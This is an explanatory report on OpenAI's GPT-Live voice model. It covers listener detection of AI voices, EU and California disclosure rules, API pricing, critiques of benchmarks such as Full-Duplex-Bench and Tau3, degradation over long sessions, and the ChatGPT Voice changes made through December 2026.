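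The title refers to the finding that people judge some AI-generated faces to be human more often than they do real faces. Lavan and colleagues didn't find this for voices, but listeners rated both kinds of AI voice as more dominant than human voices, and some as more trustworthy. The trustworthiness result is relevant to the concern about belief, although a listener could find a voice trustworthy and still not believe a false statement spoken in it.

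Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. Their participants recognized AI-generated voices as AI only about 60 percent of the time. They judged a person and that person's clone to be the same speaker about 80 percent of the time. The second result matters mainly for fraud and disputes about likeness, since ChatGPT's users can't clone a voice.

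Listeners in the study by Lavan and colleagues caught 42 percent of clones. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 60 percent, because how many AI voices people catch depends partly on how willing they are to say "AI". A suspicious listener catches more AI voices but also mistakes more real people for AI. Listeners made many mistakes in both studies.

Outside a laboratory, suspicion is even less reliable. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 callers are AI voices not cloned from a real person, and a listener suspects callers at the rates in the table. The listener would suspect about 30 of the 50 machines, but also 361 of the 950 people, so only about 8 percent of the suspicions would be correct. In practice, most people would suspect far fewer callers, because nobody has told them to expect machines, and so they would also miss more of the machines.

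### A clip is not a conversation

A listener can judge only how a voice sounds from a short recording, but in a conversation they can also notice how quickly the other party answers, whether it remembers what it said, and how it reacts to a joke or an interruption. They can also ask awkward questions, including whether it is a person.

Hearing more speech should also help by itself. Someone who is right 60 percent of the time about a single clip would be right almost 80 percent of the time if they could combine ten clips that each gave independent evidence. Clips of the same voice share many features, so the real gain would be smaller. Someone absorbed in a conversation may also pay little attention to the voice.

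*Human or Machine?* (2026), a study of systems that take in speech and answer with speech, came closer to testing conversation. It collected 2,968 human judgments of dialogues involving nine such systems and 28 people. None of the systems passed as human. Their main weaknesses were emotional expression, tone and keeping a consistent conversational personality. They handled the meaning of what people said better. Early chatbots had almost the opposite problem, because people could recognize them by what they said.

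The judges in that study assessed dialogues that had already taken place. They could notice a strange pause but couldn't interrupt or ask questions.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen let people ask questions, but only in writing. Each participant chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI at the same time, then decided which was which. Participants picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI text model, as the human 73 percent of the time when it had instructions to play a particular kind of person, and 36 percent of the time without those instructions. They picked GPT-4o 21 percent of the time.

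These results suggest that whether a model passes for a person depends heavily on its instructions. ChatGPT Voice presents itself as ChatGPT, so people would probably recognize it as an AI quickly in such a test. A developer who told the same model to play a receptionist called Anna might get a very different result.

All of these studies appeared before OpenAI released GPT-Live, so none tested it. Its voices come from the same kind of technology that fools listeners in short clips, and its timing removes one of the signs that older systems were machines. But the reviewers can't tell us whether it could pass for a person through a whole telephone call, because they knew from the start that they were talking to ChatGPT.

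### The EU's disclosure rules

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people clearly, no later than the start of an interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. The provider must build this disclosure into the design of any system meant to interact directly with people.

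The Act makes an exception where it would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person, in the circumstances, that they are dealing with an AI. This is almost certainly obvious to someone who opens an app called ChatGPT and taps its voice icon, so OpenAI probably doesn't have to begin each conversation with an announcement. The exception gives some legal support to the argument that ChatGPT's users know what they opened.

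The rule is less clear about what the other person in a translated conversation must be told. When a tourist holds out a phone and it speaks Hindi, it is fairly obvious that a machine is translating. If the phone is out of sight during a call, the listener may take the voice for a human interpreter's. OpenAI promotes live translation, so it would struggle to argue that it never meant GPT-Live to speak to a second person. A spoken introduction such as "This is an AI translation" would remove the doubt.

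A business that offers a telephone agent built on GPT-Live-1 under its own name may itself be the provider of that agent. Someone who calls a restaurant has no particular reason to expect an AI, so the exception for obvious cases is unlikely to apply.

Article 50 also requires providers to mark synthetic audio in a way that software can detect. An amendment to the Act extended the deadline to December 2, 2026 for systems on the market before August 2. GPT-Live-1 came out in July and could use that extension, but OpenAI started adding SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, to supported audio on July 31.

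Article 50 also requires an organisation to disclose when it has used AI to make a deepfake, which includes audio that falsely appears to come from a real person. ChatGPT's preset voices make such cases less likely. Companies that breach Article 50 can face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### California's bot and companion-chatbot laws

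California's bot law, SB 1001, has been in force since July 2019 and is much narrower. It bans using a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive them about the content of the conversation to sell something or influence a vote. Someone who clearly discloses the bot doesn't break the law.

Ordinary use of ChatGPT Voice falls well outside this law, because OpenAI doesn't hide that ChatGPT is an AI, and a person asking it for a recipe isn't the target of a deceptive sale. A company that passed off a GPT-Live agent on its website as a human salesperson could break the law. It's less clear whether the law covers an ordinary telephone call, because it defines a bot as an automated online account and "online" as appearing on a public website or app.

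The companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity.

OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant, but the law's definition depends on what a system can do. ChatGPT Voice talks in a human-like way, remembers earlier chats and will keep a lonely person company. People don't use it only for work, so it would be hard to fit under the exemption, and the law very likely applies.

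For adults, the duty to disclose applies if a reasonable person would mistakenly believe they were talking to a human. The operator must then clearly tell them that they aren't. As under the EU's rule, someone who has just opened ChatGPT is unlikely to be misled. A more lifelike voice doesn't change that by itself, because the duty depends on what the person would believe.

The operator must always make the disclosure to users it knows are minors. By default, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours during a continuing interaction to take a break and that it isn't human. A teenager who talks to ChatGPT for 40 minutes every evening would never reach three hours in one sitting. ChatGPT's software estimates some users' ages, and it is debatable when such an estimate counts as knowing that a user is a minor.

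SB 243 also requires a published protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services. The missed referrals that the Youth AI Safety Institute reported in October don't prove a violation, because a company can have a protocol and still miss some cases. But people harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so a court might have to decide how well a protocol must work.

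The law exempts stand-alone speakers that act as voice assistants, but only if they don't sustain a relationship with the user or produce responses likely to stir the user's emotions. According to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, OpenAI plans a portable speaker without a screen that relies entirely on GPT-Live. If that speaker remembers its owner and laughs at their jokes, OpenAI will have trouble claiming the exemption.

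## The September 2026 release to developers

On September 10, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Live-1 through the API so other companies could build it into their own apps and telephone lines. The rules on disclosing that a speaker is an AI matter more in those products than in ChatGPT.

OpenAI also published the model's knowledge cutoff with this release, having left it out in July. The model's reference page, *GPT-Live 1*, lists the cutoff as July 31, 2025. If the version in ChatGPT has the same cutoff, the answers it gives without delegating could have been almost a year out of date at launch.

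### What developers can change

OpenAI picks the background model in ChatGPT, but developers using the API pick it themselves and can choose one from another company. OpenAI suggests its cheap Luna model for scheduling and order updates, and its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, for complicated customer problems.

Developers can also describe the tone, pace and style they want in written instructions. A clinic might ask for slow, calm speech, and a pizzeria for short, brisk replies. OpenAI hasn't published a test of how closely the voice follows such instructions, but *InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent evidence on volume. It tested seven voice systems, including GPT-Live-1 through the API. When the user asked for a whisper, GPT-Live-1 whispered in 2 of 10 cases and Google's Gemini Live in 8. GPT-Live-1 also never lowered its voice when the user whispered, although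 the words of its replies suited 9 of 10 whispered or shouted requests. These requests came from the user during the conversation, so a developer's instructions might work better.

GPT-Live-1 doesn't require turn boundaries, but many existing voice applications work in turns, for instance by waiting for the end of a question before looking up the caller's account. OpenAI says the model supports turn detection, so developers can keep that structure. However, OpenAI warns in its guide to testing voice agents that the API sends no authoritative signal when a turn or a stretch of audio ends, so developers have to estimate the end. OpenAI's own test software infers it from silence, transcripts and the state of any delegated work.

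The release added support for telephone calls, which are harder to understand than speech through an app. An ordinary telephone line carries 8,000 sound samples per second, which limits it to frequencies below 4,000 hertz. Much of the difference between "s" and "f" lies above that, so names and booking codes are easy to mishear. OpenAI's guide recommends testing agents with telephone filtering, missing packets of sound and echo. In one example, an echo of the caller's request could lead a poorly designed agent to book the same table twice.

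### What a call costs

OpenAI charges $0.05 a minute for the voice model. It bills by the second for the length of the session, including any silence.

The background model is a separate charge, and it can be anything from negligible to more than the voice itself. As an invented example, suppose GPT-Live-1 delegates five times in those 10 minutes. Each time, the background model reads 4,000 tokens and writes 500, including its reasoning. The prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, its October price list:

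| Background model | Price per million tokens read / written | Background cost | Whole call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $0.325 | $0.83 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.065 | $0.57 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.003 | $0.50 |

A difficult request could use many times more reasoning tokens than this, and each web search adds a cent.

OpenAI charges by the token for GPT-Realtime-2.1, its newest turn-based voice model for developers, so its list price is hard to compare with GPT-Live's. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave many voice systems the same 40 spoken reasoning questions and converted the bill to a cost per hour of input audio. In mid-November, its *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* listed GPT-Live-1 at $5.83 with Astra and $4.47 with Sol, GPT-Realtime-2.1 at about $11, xAI's Grok Voice 3.0 at $4.80, and Google's Gemini 3.8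 Live at $0.84.

### How Full-Duplex-Bench works

OpenAI's main evidence for GPT-Live-1's conversational skill comes from Full-Duplex-Bench, a family of tests that researchers at National Taiwan University and other institutions began in 2025. Several of the research models described earlier were also tested on it. There are four versions:

| Version | What it tests |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Waiting through pauses, giving backchannels, taking the turn, and responding to interruptions |
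| 1.5 | Reacting to sound while the model is talking: an interruption, a backchannel, the user speaking to someone else, or background speech |
| 2 | Longer conversations with an automated examiner |
| 3 | Using tools in response to hesitant human speech |

Version 1.0 plays recordings to the model and checks whether it takes the turn. Saying nothing or giving a backchannel, such as "mhmm", counts as not taking it. A low rate of taking the turn is good when the user has only paused, and a high rate is good when the user has finished or interrupted. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) lists 353 samples for pauses, 55 for backchannels, 119 for turn-taking and 200 for interruptions. For backchannels, the test also compares the timing of the model's responses with the timing of human listeners' responses.

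*Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (2025) tests what a model does when another sound overlaps its speech. It classifies the model's behavior, chiefly whether it responds to the new sound or resumes what it was saying, and measures how quickly it stops and starts. A model should respond when the user interrupts, but resume after backchannels (such as "mm-hm"), background speech, or the user speaking to someone else. A turn-based system tends to do well on interruptions and badly on the rest. Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen3-Omni with a conventional turn detector, and it scored 0.97 out of 1 for interruptions, 0.01 when the user spoke to someone else, and zero for backchannels and background speech. Full-duplex models also did poorly on these cases, and none of the six systems in that comparison scored above 0.37 when the user spoke to someone else.

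In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2026), an examiner talks to the model over several turns and works through a series of goals. The tasks include everyday requests, corrections, keeping track of names and details, and safety.

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests voice systems on 100 recordings of 12 people making requests in their own words. A speaker might ask for a flight to New York and then immediately change it to Boston. A system passes only if it calls exactly the right tools and gets every detail right. The best system in April, GPT-Realtime-1.5, passed 60 percent of the time overall and 58.8 percent of the time when speakers corrected themselves. OpenAI also ran GPT-Live-1 on this version of the benchmark, with its Terra model running in the background at low reasoning effort.

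A high score on the first version doesn't guarantee a pleasant conversation, because a slow enough system will stay silent through almost any pause. Soltani and Boulianne (2026), in *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue*, ran the test on a simple cascaded system, which spoke during fewer than 1 percent of the English pauses. But it also took more than seven seconds to reply when the user had finished, and often failed to reply at all.

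The researchers then scored real people the same way, using telephone calls between French Canadian friends and relatives. People took the turn in 19 percent of the pauses, where the ideal score is zero, and in only 77 percent of the places where a reply was counted as correct. A model can therefore score better than people on this benchmark while sounding less human.

### The 30-point improvement

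OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 improved on GPT-Realtime-2.1 by 30 percentage points on Full-Duplex-Bench. In that headline claim, OpenAI doesn't specify which benchmark version or tasks the figure covers, and the choice makes a big difference to the result.

In mid-November, GPT-Realtime-2.1 at its high reasoning setting scored 95.7 percent on Artificial Analysis's own selection of Full-Duplex-Bench tasks. GPT-Live-1 scored 94.9 percent with Astra and 97.3 percent with Sol. No model could beat GPT-Realtime-2.1 by more than 4.3 points on this selection, so OpenAI must have used different tasks, settings or scoring. The two GPT-Live-1 scores differ by 2.4 points even though the voice model is the same, so differences of that size probably mean little.

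The choice of tasks is a likely reason. Artificial Analysis' Japanese methods guide, *音声対話ベンチマークの方法論*, lists four: pauses and turn-taking from version 1.0, and interruptions and backchannels by the user from version 1.5. These tasks don't test whether a model can give backchannels, ignore background speech or ignore a user who is talking to someone else. Full-duplex operation should help most with those three abilities, and OpenAI's published evaluations cover all of them.

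*InteractionBench* isn't part of the same family, but it tests similar skills and includes both OpenAI models. GPT-Live-1 passed 86 percent of the timing tests and GPT-Realtime-2.1 passed 70 percent:

| Test | GPT-Live-1 | GPT-Realtime-2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a backchannel during a long turn | 60% | 10% |
| Waits through a 1.5-second pause | 77% | 87% |
| Takes the turn on time | 97% | 93% |
| Continues after the user's backchannel | 97% | 50% |
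| Responds to an interruption | 93% | 90% |

Nearly all the advantage comes from the two backchannel tests. The older model failed half of the tests in which the user said something like "mhm", although Artificial Analysis scored it highly on a selection of tests that includes this skill. He, Xu and colleagues used a turn detector with a silence limit of 500 milliseconds, which may explain part of the disagreement between the two results.

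The same study found that GPT-Live-1's good score for pauses depended on a slow connection. The delay between OpenAI's server and the researchers' computer was about 1.5 seconds. If a user pauses from 3.0 to 4.5 seconds into a call and GPT-Live-1 starts talking at 3.6 seconds by the server's clock, its voice arrives at 5.1 seconds, when the user is already speaking again. The test counts only words that begin during the pause, so GPT-Live-1 would pass.

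After removing the delay, the researchers found that GPT-Live-1 spoke in 28 of 30 pauses, and its overall timing score fell from 86 to 56 percent. In 21 of the 30 turn-taking tests, it began its answer 0.1 to 0.5 seconds before the user finished. The corrected score doesn't justify ranking it below GPT-Realtime-2.1, because that model's server doesn't report the times needed for the same correction. With a 500-millisecond limit, GPT-Realtime-2.1 would normally end the turn during a 1.5-second pause, so the delay probably raised its score too.

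The corrected score may also be too harsh. The researchers' instructions told GPT-Live-1 to correct grammar on request, and some of what it said during the pauses was unrequested grammar advice. The test also counted as failures any backchannel during a pause and any reply that began more than 50 milliseconds early, though people often start earlier than that. Even so, GPT-Live-1 spoke in 28 of 30 pauses, so it does not seem to wait for people to think, and users with faster connections may notice this more.

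By November, GPT-Live-1 was one of several models near the top of Artificial Analysis' conversation ranking. StepAudio 3 Realtime, from the Chinese company StepFun, led with 98.9 percent, followed by Alibaba's Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus with 98.4. Grok Voice 3.0 scored 97.0 and Gemini 3.8 Live 96.1. But StepAudio took an average of 8.8 seconds to start answering spoken reasoning questions, compared with 1.2 to 1.3 seconds for GPT-Live-1.

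### Tau3 and customer service

Besides good timing, an agent needs to carry out requests correctly, such as cancelling the right order. Tau3, from the customer-service AI company Sierra, tests whether agents complete such tasks. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) describes its voice part, also called τ-Voice, in detail.

The original version has 278 tasks: 114 for a shop, 114 for a telephone company and 50 for an airline. A simulated caller might want to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct a delivery address. The agent has to identify the caller, follow the company's rules and change the right records. In the realistic condition, callers have various accents, and the simulation adds street noise, coughs, gaps in the audio and remarks meant for someone else.

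At the end of the call, software compares the company's database with the correct result, and a language model checks that the agent told the caller what it should have. A task counts only if everything is right, so an agent that does nine of ten steps correctly gets no credit. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that the agent completes on a single attempt. OpenAI's headline score gives the three businesses equal weight, so each airline task counts more than twice as much as a task from the shop.

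In early 2026, Ray and colleagues found that three voice agents completed 26 to 38 percent of tasks in realistic conditions, while GPT-5 completed 85 percent of the same tasks in text. Sierra's *𝜏-voice* reports that the best voice result had reached 67 percent by April, after xAI added explicit reasoning to its voice model.

OpenAI says GPT-Live-1 ranked first on Tau3 at its release, with GPT-6 Astra running in the background at medium reasoning effort. In November, Artificial Analysis' results placed it high but no longer first. Artificial Analysis used τ-Voice 2.0, a revised version, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The table also gives a preference rating from blind conversations and the average time before a system began answering reasoning questions.

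| System | τ-Voice 2.0, Pass@1 | Preference rating | Time to first sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1 (High) | 79.9% | 1012 | 0.61 s |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra | 74.5% | 1027 | 1.34 s |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6% | 1059 | 0.81 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | 68.6% | 966 | 1.35 s |
| GPT-Live-1 with Sol | 59.3% | 1037 | 1.24 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 High | 45.7% | 931 | 1.21 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 30.1% | 1074 | 1.18 s |

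With Astra, GPT-Live-1 leads GPT-Realtime-2.1 by almost 29 points, far too much to be chance. The order at the top is less certain because Artificial Analysis based the GPT-Live-1 figure on one run, and the margin of error is around 5 points either way if version 2.0 has about as many tasks as the original.

GPT-Live-1's test also differed slightly from the other systems'. According to a later Chinese-language copy of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, the test used Sierra's default settings for GPT-Live, which ran the simulated caller's side in real time and gave the voice model extra instructions to leave reasoning and tools to the background model. The other systems had the standard caller and no extra instructions. It's unclear whether these differences helped GPT-Live-1.

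With the same voice model, switching the background model from Sol at low effort to Astra at medium effort added 15 points. Much of the result therefore depends on the background model, as it did with OpenAI's July scores. A business that connects Luna to save money should expect a lower success rate than the first-place Tau3 score.

The preference ratings compare GPT-Live-1 with rivals, which OpenAI's own July test did not do. According to Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, people hold live conversations with unidentified systems on tasks such as booking a dental appointment or ordering a takeaway. The ratings use the Elo system from chess. On the usual Elo scale, GPT-Live-1's lead of about 100 points over GPT-Realtime-2.1 means that people would prefer it nearly two times out of three. They would choose it over Gemini 3.8 Live only about 44 percent of the time, although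 that gap is small enough to be uncertain. Gemini 3.8 Live completed fewer than a third of the τ-Voice tasks, so how much people like a voice agent on simple errands is a poor guide to how it handles difficult ones.

### What customers reported

OpenAI also quotes companies that tried GPT-Live-1 early in its announcement. The only figure about conversations comes from Speak, which reported almost 80 percent fewer interruptions in its language tutor than with older systems. The announcement doesn't include the names of those systems, the number of learners who took part, or the definition of an interruption.

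Yelp uses GPT-Live-1 in Yelp Host, which answers restaurants' calls about reservations and food orders. Yelp's chief technology officer, Alex Levy, reported "meaningful improvements in call handling rates" and said callers were speaking in fuller, more natural sentences. He gave no numbers. A call handling rate could be the share of calls the system answers, or the share it completes without passing the caller to staff. Callers might speak more naturally because they think a person has answered.

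Tony Stoyanov, whose company handles calls from medical patients, said that replacing a cascaded system with GPT-Live-1 removed 23,000 lines of code, or 80 percent of the total. This claim is easier to believe than the others because a full-duplex model handles tasks that developers previously had to program, such as stopping the speech when a caller interrupts. But it concerns the developers' workload and gives little information about the calls.

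OpenAI chose these customers for a product announcement, so companies with disappointing results were unlikely to be included. The announcement doesn't describe how any of the companies measured their results. One fair test of Yelp's claim would be to send calls at random to the old and new systems over the same weeks and compare how many callers got the table or meal they wanted.

### Long conversations

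OpenAI also says that GPT-Live-1 in the API tracks context better and holds a better conversation over long sessions. It doesn't specify a session length or give measurements to support this claim.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) show why it needs some in their October paper, *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models*. They tested Moshi, PersonaPlex, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Raon-SpeechChat, but not GPT-Live.

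Each model held 90 simulated conversations in English, each meant to last ten minutes. The researchers used three personalities for the simulated user and ten everyday topics, with three conversations for each combination. The user's remarks depended on what the model had just said. If the model failed to answer, the user rephrased the remark, and the session ended after three failures in a row. The researchers then measured each minute separately.

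All four models got much worse, in different ways:

- **Moshi** stopped answering. Its share of missed replies jumped from 12.7 percent in the eighth minute to 70.2 percent in the ninth, and 96.7 percent of its sessions had ended early by the ten-minute mark.
- **PersonaPlex** declined throughout the conversation. Its average quality score fell from 4.90 out of 5 in the first minute to 1.08 in the last.
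- **Raon-SpeechChat** held up until the last two or three minutes, but its quality score then fell to 1.03, from 4.62 at the start.
- **MiniCPM-o 4.5** still made sense when it spoke, but its typical delay grew from 0.39 to 1.89 seconds by the ninth minute. Two-thirds of its sessions ended early.

In the last minute, almost none of the words that PersonaPlex and Raon-SpeechChat produced as text were recognisable in their speech. Some conversations broke down into noises that weren't speech, and the models' voices drifted from how they had sounded at the start.

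The simulated users never interrupted or gave backchannels, so the conversation was easy by full-duplex standards. Kim and colleagues suggest that the growing history caused the problem, because it fills up with acoustic details and control tokens as well as words.

To remedy this, they trained each model to behave in a long conversation as it does in a short one. The model learned from a copy of itself that started afresh for each part of the conversation, with a written summary of what came before. They also compressed the older history and kept only the recent part in full. Together, the two changes reduced the decline in speech content and voice consistency by 71 to 96 percent across the three models they trained this way. The improvement lasted for 20 minutes, twice the length of the training conversations.

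GPT-Live is similar to that teacher in that its API starts a new copy of the voice engine with a shortened history when a conversation approaches the context limit. This may prevent the kind of collapse that happened to the four models, though it loses some details. But the open models began to fail within minutes, and the restart wouldn't help if GPT-Live's speech deteriorated before the conversation neared the limit.

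The limited evidence on GPT-Live is encouraging. Willison's hour-long walk with the preview version would have been impossible with a model that behaved like Moshi. *InteractionBench* also includes ten conversations of 22 to 24 turns, with questions that test whether the system remembers what the user said. Some are trick questions, such as which shop to visit when the user never named one. GPT-Live-1 answered 44 of 52 correctly, compared with 46 for Gemini Live, 35 for GPT-Realtime-2.1 and 7 of 50 for Moshi.

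The user in those conversations asked for replies of fewer than ten words, so 24 turns took far less time than a long support call or language lesson. The test also gave each conversation a single score, so it couldn't show whether the system got worse towards the end. Kim and colleagues' minute-by-minute method would show this for GPT-Live. At $0.05 a minute, the voice model would cost $45 for 90 ten-minute conversations.

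## Changes to ChatGPT Voice from September to December 2026

OpenAI gave ChatGPT Voice access to people's other apps two weeks after releasing GPT-Live-1 to developers. In October it replaced the voice model, and in November it announced that it would remove the two older voice modes from ChatGPT's settings on December 11.

### Plugins and longer tasks

The September 23 update added plugins to ChatGPT Voice, brought it to ChatGPT Work on the web and on phones, and made GPT-6 available as the background model (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI just upgraded ChatGPT Voice in three ways*).

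Since September, GPT-Live has been able to use the plugins already available to a person's account, with the same permissions and usage limits, according to OpenAI's release notes. This includes free users, who can use the plugins their plan supports. A user with a calendar plugin can now ask aloud about next week's appointments, which previously required typing. On October 27, OpenAI also released plugins for Apple's iCloud Mail and Calendar on all plans. These can search messages and update calendar events, so an iPhone user should be able to move a dentist's appointment by voice.

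Mistakes matter more once ChatGPT can act on a request. In July, a misheard name usually meant a wrong answer, but with an email plugin it could mean a message to the wrong person. In the Tencent researchers' test through the API, GPT-Live-1 also had trouble dropping requests that the user had withdrawn. This is only a nuisance when the request is for a weather forecast, but it could also lead ChatGPT to cancel a meeting the user had decided to keep.

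Written responses appear in the chat during the call, so people can check what ChatGPT has done if they can look at a screen. The portable speaker that OpenAI reportedly plans has no screen, so to be equally safe, it would have to read the recipient's name and the message aloud before sending it.

The plugins could also weaken the cybersecurity argument in OpenAI's July system card, which relied partly on the voice models' limited tools, if GPT-Live operates them directly. If GPT-Live instead delegates each plugin request to the background model, the voice model has no new tools of its own and the argument still applies. The release notes don't specify which model operates the plugins.

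In September 2026, Voice in ChatGPT Work became available in browsers and on phones. It had previously worked only in the desktop app. Users can ask ChatGPT Work to make a presentation, use connected apps or carry out a task on a website. If they end the call before the task is finished, it can continue in text.

Atty Eleti, who leads ChatGPT Voice, predicted in July that people would use voice to manage agents over long periods. OpenAI introduced such agents, called dots, on September 29. A dot runs on GPT-6 Astra, has its own computer in the cloud, and keeps working on a goal between conversations. At launch, OpenAI offered dots only to some subscribers on its more expensive plans, and Pro subscribers in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area couldn't get one.

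OpenAI released a separate plugin for meetings on the same day. It takes notes and writes a summary. It suits meetings better than GPT-Live, which may start talking even after being asked to stay quiet. OpenAI deletes the meeting audio once the notes are ready, but keeps GPT-Live audio for 30 days. The plugin is in beta for Pro and Business users of the Mac app.

### The current background model

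OpenAI brought GPT-6 to Voice much faster than GPT-5.6:

| Background model | First release | Available in Voice | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July 9 (planned date) | September 9 | Two months |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | September 23 | Around three weeks |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | September 22 | September 23 | One day |

Astra is the most capable of the three GPT-6 models, Sol is in the middle, and Luna is the smallest. Hall reports that all three can power Voice but doesn't explain which users get which model.

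Most of the first people to use GPT-6 by voice may have been ChatGPT Work users. OpenAI released Sol and Luna in Work and Codex on September 22, separately from the models in ordinary chats. Its note about the Voice update the next day covers plugins and Work but doesn't mention GPT-6.

Ordinary typed chats used GPT-6 from October 7. Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users got Sol, while Free and Go users got Luna. Pro subscribers could still use Astra through a special reasoning option. If Voice divides the models in the same way, GPT-Live passes a free user's hard questions to Luna and a Plus subscriber's to Sol. Go subscribers would also get Luna for hard questions, although in July they got the larger voice model along with Plus and Pro subscribers.

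This difference could affect the answers considerably. In Artificial Analysis' customer-service test, GPT-Live-1 did much worse with Sol at low effort than with Astra at medium effort, and Luna is smaller than both.

GPT-6 is the latest generation publicly confirmed for ChatGPT Voice, but OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, covers newer versions of Astra and Sol. GPT-6.2 will probably reach Voice soon, if it hasn't already, because OpenAI promised in July to keep updating the background model and the delays in September were short.

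GPT-6 also brought a feature to typed chats that lets it begin an answer while it is still thinking or using tools, then add more findings without another prompt. In a voice conversation, this could replace some of the "let me check" remarks with real information. But if later findings supersede the start of an answer, a listener can't skip it as a reader could, and may hang up before hearing the update. OpenAI didn't mention Voice when it announced the feature.

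### GPT-Live-1.1 and GPT-Live-1.1 Quip

On October 15, OpenAI began replacing the voice models in ChatGPT with GPT-Live-1.1 and a mini version, GPT-Live-1.1 Quip. In the announcement, OpenAI didn't specify which plans get which model. Free users had the mini version in July, so they presumably have Quip now.

The main improvement is in accents. OpenAI acknowledged in July that they were a weakness and now describes them as more natural across languages. It also added voices for French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Mexican Spanish, and an English voice called Bubbie. The available voices can vary by region and account.

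This could be the most important change since launch for people learning a language, because they may copy whatever accent they hear. They also have to pick a voice whose accent suits their purpose. Speakers in Mexico pronounce the "c" in *gracias* like an "s", while most people in Madrid pronounce it like the "th" in "think". Someone preparing to move to Spain who practices with the Mexican voice would therefore learn a different pronunciation from the one most people use in Madrid.

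OpenAI gave no measurements with the announcement. A convincing test would have native speakers rate the same sentences from GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1.1 without knowing which model produced each. It should also include languages that did not get a new voice, to show how much the model itself has improved.

GPT-Live-1.1 also has more ways to tell the user that it is searching. This should help, because hearing the same "let me check" before every answer soon becomes tiresome. But OpenAI promised more variety, not that the model would use these phrases less often. The new phrases also give the user no more information about how long the search will take. People who disliked the number of filler noises in July may not notice much difference.

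OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for GPT-Live-1.1. The July scores, including the lower one for emotional reliance, are for GPT-Live-1, which OpenAI has since replaced in ChatGPT. Retraining a model to speak differently can also change what it says, so those scores may not apply to GPT-Live-1.1. The results of outside tests of interruptions, pauses and dropped requests may not apply either, because those tests also used GPT-Live-1.

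### What changes on December 11

OpenAI announced on November 10 that it would retire Advanced and Standard Voice Mode. Both remain available until December 11, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets Dec. 11 Cutoff for ChatGPT’s Advanced and Standard Voice* (2026). Users who have chosen either mode will then move to GPT-Live automatically.

The change doesn't reach everyone and everything on the same day. Internetua's *Мінус два режими* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on an article in Interesting Engineering, gives more of the details:

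| Affected users or features | From December 11 |
|---|---|
| People who chose Advanced or Standard | Move to GPT-Live |
| Old voice conversations | Stay in the history, and GPT-Live answers if the user continues them |
| Live video and screen sharing | Continue to use Advanced |
| Custom GPTs | Lose Advanced |
| Some organisations, including those that need FedRAMP | Move later |

Reports differ on what happens to custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions. Internetua describes only the loss of Advanced Voice Mode, while the headline of 日本時事新聞's *ChatGPTの旧音声2種とカスタムGPT、12月11日に終了* (2026) says custom GPTs themselves end on December 11.

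FedRAMP is the US government's security programme for cloud services. Customers who depend on it can normally use only approved services, which is probably why they have extra time.

People who move from Standard will also be subject to GPT-Live's 30-day rule on recordings. OpenAI normally deletes Standard's audio after transcribing it, and some people may have chosen Standard for this reason. They will have to accept the longer storage or stop using voice conversations.

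### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI wants to offer one voice experience instead of three, McNeal (2026) reports in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month*. The company says voice use has nearly doubled since GPT-Live came out and that nearly everyone who uses voice in ChatGPT now uses the new model.

The second figure is a weaker sign of preference than it seems, because GPT-Live was the default. Its share includes people who never open the settings, whether or not they prefer it. Even a tiny share of people using older modes could be a large group. If 50 million people talked to ChatGPT each week and 1 percent of them chose an older mode, that would be half a million people.

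The growth figure depends on whether OpenAI counted people, conversations or minutes. Counting minutes would favour a full-duplex model. For example, someone who used to ask five one-minute questions a week would double their minutes by also leaving GPT-Live open for five minutes while they cook, even if most of the extra time is silence. Some growth may also have come from new places to use Voice, such as Codex and ChatGPT Work, or from growth in ChatGPT as a whole.

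It would also be wrong to double the July figure of 150 million people a week, because that included dictation.

Still, a near doubling in four months fits the favourable early reviews, since a voice that people disliked probably wouldn't have grown so quickly. Three systems are more work to maintain than one because each needs its own safety tests and fixes.

### Why video still needs Advanced

ChatGPT will keep using Advanced for live video and screen sharing because GPT-Live doesn't support either yet. OpenAI hasn't set a date for adding them.

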